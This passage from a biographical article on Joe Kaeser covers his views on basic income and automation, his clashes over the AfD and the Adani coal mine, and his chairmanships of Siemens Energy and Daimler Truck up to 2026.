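Kaeser was partly to blame for the misunderstanding. The words "a kind of" left room for conditions, but in the German debate of 2016 "basic income" usually meant the unconditional version. Germany already had a means-tested payment for people without work, worth about €400 a month plus housing costs for a single adult. If Kaeser had something conditional in mind, he needed to explain how it would differ from this, and his clarification did not. It also made his prediction much less radical than it first sounded. He might have meant only that more people would need help from the existing welfare state, or that this help would have to become more generous.

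Three months later, in *Manager Magazin*, the former Deutsche Telekom board member Thomas Sattelberger attacked business leaders "from Siemens to Telekom to SAP" for joining the supporters of an unconditional basic income. He did not name Kaeser. In *Führungszeugnis*, Sattelberger (2017) objected that they had not worked out what it would cost, who would pay, or what kind of society would support people without expecting anything from them. He also doubted the forecast behind the idea, arguing that over the next decade Germany would lose more jobs because its workforce was shrinking than because of robots. He thought this gave the country ten years to solve its real problem, a lack of qualifications, by retraining people for work that machines could not do.

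Kaeser had already distanced himself from payments without effort, so the objection to them does not apply to his position. His position still raises the question of cost, because even a conditional scheme needs a budget and rules about who qualifies. His next statements on retraining showed that he largely agreed with Sattelberger's point about it.

### Robot taxes and burning cars

By January 2018 Kaeser was treating basic income as an open question. In *The world is changing. Here’s how companies must adapt* (2018), an essay for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he predicted that digital technology would eliminate millions of jobs and create millions of new ones. He warned that if governments and companies managed the change badly, societies would divide into winners and losers and slide into unrest. He wanted businesses to measure success by their value to society rather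 than shareholder value alone, and called on them to join governments in training workers throughout their lives.

He then turned to what he called the tough questions, including "Do we need a guaranteed basic income?" and whether governments should tax software and robots, but he answered neither. In 2016 he had called a kind of basic income unavoidable, so he sounded less certain in the essay. He had not necessarily changed his mind, since a guaranteed income can either come with conditions or go to everyone.

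He was more specific about the car industry. In July 2018 he told reporters that if German carmakers failed to manage the shift to electric vehicles, there would still be cars in the streets, "but they won't be electric, they'll be burning". He said Germany's success depended on this one industry, and its failure would make the job cuts at Siemens's turbine plants "look like a small story". The Guardian (2018) reported his estimate that the move away from combustion engines could eliminate up to almost a third of jobs. As Sachgau pointed out, Kaeser had a commercial interest because Siemens sold automation equipment to carmakers and their suppliers. It stood to lose orders if they declined and to gain if they rebuilt their factories for electric cars. That does not make the warning wrong, but he offered no evidence that job losses on this scale would lead to violence.

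In October 2018, when Siemens announced a new technology campus in Berlin, Kaeser asked how Germany could hold together "an increasingly split society". He said that Silicon Valley, where he had once worked, had multibillionaires "whom we all glorify" alongside people who were able to work but had no home, and that Germany was well on the way to the same condition. Even in Munich, he said, people with ordinary jobs struggled to find housing. Xinhua Silk Road's *Siemens CEO* (2018), a report from the German agency dpa, noted that Siemens planned to build homes as well as laboratories on the Berlin site.

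No statement by Kaeser on AI and employment from 2025 or 2026 has been found, so it is unknown whether he still expects a kind of basic income.

### The AfD and Saudi Arabia

His worry about a divided society also shaped his response to the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), an anti-immigration party that entered the federal parliament in September 2017 with 13 percent of the vote. In *Kommentar Joe Kaeser zu den Ergebnissen der Bundestagswahl*, Kaeser (2017) called the result a defeat for Germany's elites. He wrote that they had dismissed AfD voters as people on the fringes of society and had "again stood by and watched". He included himself in this criticism and asked for more investment in education and training.

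He was harsher towards the party's leaders. In May 2018 Alice Weidel, who led the AfD in parliament, said in a debate that "headscarf girls" and "knife men" living on benefits would not secure Germany's prosperity. Kaeser replied on Twitter that he preferred headscarf girls to the League of German Girls, the Nazi organisation for girls. He added that Weidel's nationalism was harming the country's reputation abroad, where most of its prosperity came from. The Nazi comparison risked alienating the voters he had wanted to win back eight months earlier.

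Kaeser withdrew from an investment conference in Riyadh after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul on 2 October 2018, three weeks before the event. Siemens confirmed his withdrawal, and he published his reasons online. In 2014, by contrast, he had defended his visit to Putin by arguing that talking was better than staying away.

### The Adani coal mine

The dispute that drew the most protest was over a contract worth only about €18 million. In December 2019 Siemens agreed to supply signalling for a railway linking the coast to the Carmichael coal mine, which the Indian group Adani was developing in Queensland, Australia. Climate activists wanted Siemens to pull out because the railway would open up a large new source of coal while the company was promising to make its own operations carbon neutral by 2030. Kaeser promised to look into the matter.

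On 10 January 2020 Kaeser met Luisa Neubauer, a 23-year-old organiser of the Fridays for Future school strikes in Germany, and offered her a seat on a supervisory body at Siemens Energy, which Siemens was preparing to spin off. Neubauer refused, saying that the position would oblige her to represent the company's interests and prevent her from judging it independently. She suggested giving the seat to a climate scientist instead, but Kaeser declined, saying that Siemens already had enough experts. Neubauer's reason was sound, at least for a seat on the supervisory board, because German law requires board members to act in the company's interest.

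Two days after the meeting, Kaeser announced that Siemens would keep the contract. He admitted in an open letter that the company should have examined the project more carefully before signing. But he argued that it had given its word and had no legally and economically responsible way out. He also wrote that the mine would go ahead with or without Siemens. Neubauer called the decision inexcusable, and protesters gathered outside the annual meeting in Munich in February.

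Kaeser's argument that Siemens had to honor its contract was stronger than his argument that the mine would go ahead anyway. Customers who buy trains or power plants need to know that Siemens will deliver even when a project becomes unpopular. But a supplier can say of almost any order that someone else would fill it, and that argument would have justified signing the contract as well as keeping it. Kaeser also announced a sustainability board with the power to stop critical projects, so that Siemens would in future weigh such objections before it signed.

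## Chairing Siemens Energy and Daimler Truck, 2020–2026

After leaving Siemens in February 2021, Kaeser worked mainly as a supervisory board chair. He has chaired Siemens Energy's board since September 2020 and Daimler Truck's since the company became independent in December 2021.

### What a chair can decide

A German supervisory board appoints and oversees the executives and approves the operating plan and important corporate decisions, according to *Supervisory Board*, a page on Daimler Truck's website. It can stop the managing board from buying a competitor, for example, but it is not allowed to run the company, so it cannot tell the engineers which turbine to build.

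Each of the two companies has ten shareholder representatives and ten employee representatives on its board, so votes can be tied. The chair normally has one vote but gets two in the repeat ballot after a tie, which lets the shareholders' side decide the outcome. New executives need a two-thirds majority in the first ballot. If a candidate falls short, a mediation committee makes a proposal, and a simple majority is enough in the next ballot. Daimler Truck's profile of Kaeser lists him as head of this committee and of the one that looks for new shareholder representatives.

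A chair exerts much of his influence informally, by preparing the meetings and talking to the chief executive between them. Daimler Truck pays its chair a base fee of €360,000 a year, plus fees for committee work. Daimler Truck (2026) proposed capping its chief executive's pay at €12 million.

### From chief executive of Siemens to chair of Siemens Energy

Kaeser joined Siemens Energy's supervisory board on 25 September 2020, three days before its shares began trading, as one of the representatives Siemens was entitled to under the spin-off terms. He remained chief executive of Siemens, the new company's largest shareholder, until the following February, so he held both that job and the chair of Siemens Energy for four months.

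Under Kaeser's leadership, Siemens decided which businesses would go into Siemens Energy. In March 2020 it dropped the two managers it had first chosen to lead the new company. Christian Bruch, an executive from the industrial gas company Linde, became chief executive that May.

The obvious objection to this was that a chair has to judge whether the company's businesses are sound, so Kaeser would be judging his own work. German law makes former executives wait two years before they join the supervisory board of the same company, unless holders of more than 25 percent of the votes propose them. The rule did not apply to Kaeser because Siemens Energy was legally a different company, but it was meant to prevent the same kind of conflict.

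Investors again questioned his independence before the February 2025 annual meeting, where he stood for re-election. According to Wind Insider (2025), the company responded that he had never been chief executive of Siemens Energy and had left Siemens more than four years earlier. The first point is accurate but weak, since he had spent seven years running the group that owned the business. The second is better, although he had left only a few weeks more than four years earlier and some of the company's worst problems dated from his time at Siemens.

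Siemens Energy also made a concession in December 2024, when the supervisory board gave more power to its Lead Independent Director, Hubert Lienhard, whose job is to give investors a contact other than the chair. Lienhard received permanent seats on two important committees and took charge of the one that deals with executive pay. After the meeting, the board, including its employee representatives, unanimously re-elected Kaeser as chair.

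### Siemens Gamesa, from merger to takeover

The question of his independence mattered most at Siemens Gamesa, the wind turbine maker that nearly brought Siemens Energy down. In June 2016 Siemens, under Kaeser, agreed to merge its wind business with Spain's Gamesa, and the merger closed in April 2017. Siemens was strong in offshore turbines, while Gamesa sold onshore ones and had a good position in India and Latin America. Siemens received 59 percent of the merged company. Gamesa's shareholders kept the rest and received about €1 billion in cash. In 2020 Siemens bought another 8 percent from the Spanish utility Iberdrola, then transferred its 67 percent stake to Siemens Energy in the spin-off.

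Siemens Energy thus controlled Siemens Gamesa without fully owning it. It had to include the wind company's results in its own accounts, but Siemens Gamesa was separately listed, with its own board and outside shareholders, which limited how closely the parent could examine its business. From 2021 Siemens Gamesa issued repeated profit warnings. Steel and transport had become more expensive, and the company was struggling to bring a new onshore turbine, the 5.X, into production. In March 2022 Jochen Eickholt, a member of Siemens Energy's managing board, became Siemens Gamesa's chief executive.

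Two months later Siemens Energy offered €18.05 a share for the third of Siemens Gamesa it did not own, about €4 billion in all. By early 2023 it held nearly all the shares and had delisted Siemens Gamesa.

The worst news came after the takeover. On the evening of 22 June 2023, Siemens Energy withdrew its profit forecast because a technical review had found that parts of its onshore turbines, including rotor blades and bearings, were failing far more often than expected. Its shares fell 37 percent the next day. In August the company estimated the cost of the onshore faults at €1.6 billion and reported further charges for its offshore business, where it was having trouble increasing production. It ended fiscal 2023 with a loss of €4.6 billion.

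In Siemens Energy's *Supervisory Board extends contract with CEO Christian Bruch*, from September 2024, Kaeser said that the improvements in transparency and access hoped for from the takeover had come, but had revealed "fundamental shortcomings". This is a fair argument for taking full control, since Siemens Energy already carried most of the losses and needed access to the business to repair it. It is also an admission that the managing board proposed a €4 billion purchase, and the supervisory board accepted it, before either knew what was wrong.

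Siemens Gamesa brought out the 5.X in 2019, two years after the merger, when Siemens was its majority owner and Kaeser was chief executive of Siemens. He therefore cannot attribute the faults to something Gamesa brought to the merger, although Siemens Gamesa's managers were responsible for testing the turbines. Kaeser led Siemens at the time of the merger and chaired Siemens Energy at the time of the takeover.

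### The state-backed guarantees

By the autumn of 2023 the losses were also threatening the healthy businesses. Customers who order a power plant or a grid connection pay part of the price years before delivery, and want a bank to promise compensation if the supplier fails. Siemens Energy had more than €100 billion of outstanding orders and needed many such guarantees, but banks had become reluctant to issue them. On 26 October 2023 the company confirmed that it was talking to the German government about help. Its shares lost about another third of their value and fell below €7.

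In November the company, its banks and the government agreed that the banks would provide guarantees of €12 billion. The federal government did not lend the company any money, but would cover €7.5 billion of the guarantees if Siemens Energy defaulted. In return, Siemens Energy could not pay dividends or managing board bonuses while it used the state's support. Siemens helped by buying 18 percent of its own listed Indian subsidiary from Siemens Energy for €2.1 billion.

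The episode is evidence against splitting up Siemens. Siemens reported a record profit of €8.5 billion in the same month, and an energy division inside such a strong group could probably have obtained its guarantees without taxpayer support. For shareholders who had received shares in both companies in 2020, the state in effect protected one investment while the other prospered.

Siemens Energy replaced the state guarantee with ordinary bank guarantees in 2025 and could pay dividends again. The supervisory board then approved a one-off share award for the managing board. Siemens Energy's *Erklärung zur Unternehmensführung*, its governance statement, says the award was meant to encourage the executives to reach defined targets in the first years after the guarantee. They can sell the shares at the end of fiscal 2027, although the German corporate governance code recommends waiting four years.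 The board disclosed this departure from the code, as the law requires. Even so, a short wait is an odd choice for a company whose worst losses came from turbines that failed years after their sale.

### The recovery, fiscal 2024–2026

Siemens Energy returned to profit in fiscal 2024, but only with the help of asset sales, including the Indian stake. Its results were much stronger in the next two years.

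| Fiscal year | Revenue | Profit or loss after tax | Siemens Gamesa, before special items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €31.1 billion | –€4.6 billion | –€4.3 billion |
| 2024 | €34.5 billion | €1.3 billion | –€1.8 billion |
| 2025 | €39.1 billion | €1.7 billion | –€1.4 billion |
| 2026 | €44.2 billion | €4.1 billion | about break-even |

On 11 November, Siemens Energy reported a record profit for fiscal 2026, according to LKZ's *4,1 Milliarden Euro* (2026). In its *Earnings release Q4 FY 2025*, the company had forecast a margin before special items of 9 to 11 percent and free cash flow before tax of €4 billion to €5 billion. The actual figures were 12.4 percent and €8.8 billion, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). Cash grew faster than profit partly because customers pay deposits on turbines they will receive years later.

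Most of the improvement came from gas turbines and grid equipment. trend's *Siemens Energy beglückt Aktionäre mit Dividendensprung* (2026) credited much of the growth to AI data centres, which need both. Orders rose by almost 19 percent to about €68 billion in fiscal 2026. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and some operators buy their own gas turbines because a grid connection would take years. Three companies build most of the world's large gas turbines, so they can raise prices when orders exceed their factories' capacity.

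Besides data centres, Siemens Energy's *Earnings Release Q4 FY 2025* cited electrification, the digitalization of industry and the growing share of renewable energy, all of which require bigger and newer grids. Less than ten years earlier, Kaeser had cut thousands of jobs at Siemens because there was little demand for large gas turbines.

Siemens Gamesa contributed by reducing its losses. It made €23 million before special items in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, compared with a loss of €303 million a year earlier. The profit is tiny for a company of its size, and one good quarter does not prove that the turbines now on sale will last.

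Shareholders who kept their Siemens Energy shares made large gains. An investor with 100 Siemens shares received 50 Siemens Energy shares in 2020. These were worth about €1,100 on the first day of trading, less than €350 at the low point in October 2023, and €6,450 after the results in November 2026, when the share price was €129. Siemens Energy proposed raising the dividend from €0.70 to €2.30 a share and said it would buy back up to €9 billion of its own shares by the end of fiscal 2030.

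### Bruch's part and the supervisory board's

Bruch and his managing board made the operating decisions behind the recovery. They proposed the takeover of Siemens Gamesa, negotiated with the government, reorganised the turbine and grid businesses and decided how fast to expand the factories. Rising demand would have helped any chief executive, but Bruch also had to be able to meet it.

In 2013 the supervisory board of Siemens removed Peter Löscher after his second profit warning of the year and gave Kaeser his job. Bruch presided over a far larger loss at Siemens Energy, but Kaeser and the supervisory board kept him. On 25 September 2024, when the recovery had started but Siemens Gamesa was still making heavy losses, the board extended his contract by five years to April 2030. Kaeser praised him for leading the company through turbulent times and improving the conventional business. Results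 since then support the decision, which is probably the clearest success of Kaeser's time as chair, although the credit belongs to the whole board.

The board also changed its own membership. Ralf Thomas, the finance chief of Siemens, had led the audit committee, which monitors the accounts and internal controls. When Thomas left the board, Kaeser called him one of the spin-off's main architects, according to Siemens Energy. Kaeser and Thomas had thus both helped put together the company they were responsible for checking when the losses at Siemens Gamesa came to light. Laurence Mulliez, a financial expert from outside Siemens, had succeeded Thomas as head of the committee before he left the board, Siemens Energy announced. The economist Veronika Grimm and the former Lufthansa finance chief Simone Menne joined the board in 2024.

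In September 2026 Matthias Rebellius, another Siemens executive, also left the supervisory board, leaving Kaeser as the only one of the three representatives Siemens had sent in 2020. Pekka Lundmark, the former head of Nokia, replaced Rebellius, as Dow Jones reported in *Siemens Energy holt früheren Nokia-Chef Lundmark in den Aufsichtsrat* (2026). Lundmark had run the Finnish energy company Fortum before Nokia, so he knows the customers' side of the business.

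### The plan to separate Transformation of Industry

On 25 August 2026 Siemens Energy announced that it would make its Transformation of Industry division, which builds steam turbines, compressors for the oil industry and equipment that produces hydrogen, independent. The division's revenue was about €5.7 billion in fiscal 2025, around half that of either the gas turbine or the grid division. According to trend's *Siemens Energy plant Abspaltung der Industriesparte* (2026), the company wanted to stop including the division in its accounts but keep a "substantial minority stake". It might bring in outside investors or list the division on the stock exchange. Bloomberg reported that several financial investors were interested and that the division could be worth more than €10 billion.

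Siemens Energy argued that the division had to compete for investment with faster-growing businesses, and that keeping the structure would limit its opportunities. Kaeser had used almost the same argument for Healthineers ten years earlier. A separation of this size needs the supervisory board's approval, but Bruch has led the plan in public, and there is no evidence that Kaeser originated it.

In November Bruch told journalists that talks with investors would begin in the spring of 2027 and that the process would take time. He expected the company to keep well over 20 percent and said the rough internal figure was 40 percent, trend reported. Selling a majority to investors would bring in money, unlike the spin-off of 2020. Who buys the division may matter more to its 17,000 employees, because a financial investor usually wants to sell again within several years, while a spin-off would leave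 them in a listed company.

### Daimler Truck

Kaeser's second chairmanship, at Daimler Truck, also followed the division of a German group. In December 2021 Daimler separated its lorry and bus business, giving its shareholders 65 percent of Daimler Truck and keeping 35 percent. The remaining company renamed itself Mercedes-Benz Group. Kaeser had sat on Daimler's supervisory board since 2014, so he had helped to oversee the separation, but he had never managed the lorry business. The objection that he would be checking his own work was therefore much weaker than at Siemens Energy.

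Under an agreement from August 2021, Mercedes-Benz may still propose eight of the ten shareholder representatives on Daimler Truck's board, and it votes only on those eight. In February 2026 it proposed Kaeser again. Daimler Truck nevertheless considered him independent, and argued that the agreement prevents Mercedes-Benz from being a controlling shareholder.

The most important appointment of his time there was Karin Rådström as chief executive. On 4 September 2024, the supervisory board chose Rådström, who ran the Mercedes-Benz lorry business, to succeed Martin Daum from 1 October, according to Daimler Truck's *Supervisory Board decides on personnel changes in the Board of Management* (2024). Her contract runs to the end of January 2029. Truck and Bus' *NEW BOSS* reported that Daum, who had spent nearly four decades with the company, stayed on the managing board until the end of 2024 to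 help with the handover.

Rådström took over as the market weakened. In his spring 2025 letter to shareholders (Daimler Truck, 2025), Kaeser warned of growing trade conflicts and mentioned continuing talks with the General Works Council. That summer Daimler Truck announced plans to cut about 5,000 jobs in Germany by 2030. Michael Brecht, the head of the works council, is also Kaeser's deputy on the supervisory board, so the two men deal with each other over both the company's strategy and its consequences for employees.

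In *Eröffnungsrede des Aufsichtsratsvorsitzenden*, Kaeser (2026) reported that Daimler Truck had revenue of €45.9 billion and adjusted operating profit of €3.8 billion in 2025. Both were lower than in 2024, but he thought the company had done well despite heavy extra burdens, especially tariffs. He said that it had clearly narrowed the gap in profitability to its best competitors, and that its North American lorries and its buses had overtaken their main rivals. The gap could have narrowed because competitors did worse, so the claim does not by itself show that Daimler Truck improved.

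Kaeser listed the choice of factory sites, the development of self-driving lorries and hydrogen technology, and a merger in Japan among the decisions before the supervisory board in 2025. In the merger, Daimler Truck combined its subsidiary Mitsubishi Fuso with Hino, a lorry maker that belonged to Toyota. The new parent company, Archion, began trading on the Tokyo stock exchange on 1 April 2026, according to Daimler Truck (2026).

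All ten shareholder seats came up for election on 6 May 2026. Shareholders re-elected Kaeser and three others, confirmed two court-appointed members, and chose four new ones, including Wayne Eyre, a retired general who had led Canada's armed forces. His selection fits a priority in Kaeser's 2026 shareholder letter, selective expansion of the defence business (Daimler Truck, 2026). Terms now end in different years, so the ten seats will not all come up for election at once again.

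Like Siemens Energy's board, Daimler Truck's board created the post of Lead Independent Director. The company explained that it might need one if proxy advisers, the firms that tell investors how to vote, stopped regarding the chair as independent. The board gave the post to Kurt Sievers, according to Daimler Truck's *Shareholders elect proposed Supervisory Board members and approve dividend of 1.90 euros* (2026). Sievers was chief executive of the chip maker NXP from 2020 to 2025, and Kaeser sat on NXP's board until 2022. Their earlier work together does not disqualify Sievers, but investors who want someone to check Kaeser's influence might have preferred a director who had not worked with him. Shareholders showed little discontent at the meeting, where 98.8 percent of votes approved Kaeser's conduct in 2025, according to Daimler Truck's *Voting Results* (2026).

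The board also extended the contracts of three executives, including finance chief Eva Scherer, to 2032. Yvonne Bettkober joined from Audi as head of personnel on 1 October 2026. Her arrival gave the managing board equal numbers of women and men, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Im Daimler-Truck-Vorstand besteht schon bald Parität* (2026) had predicted the day before.

### Terms of office and other posts

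According to his company CV of March 2026, Kaeser's term at Siemens Energy lasts until the annual meeting that votes on fiscal 2028, which means early 2029. His term at Daimler Truck runs until the 2030 meeting, which covers the 2029 financial year. Daimler Truck's website still listed him as chair in August 2026, and no report of a change at either company had appeared by early December. The companies' pages on him mention no successor.

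Kaeser has also been a director of Linde since 2021 and has chaired the advisory council of the Munich Security Conference since 2023. The German corporate governance code recommends at most five seats on the boards of listed companies and counts a chairmanship as two, so his two chairmanships and his Linde seat put him at the recommended limit.
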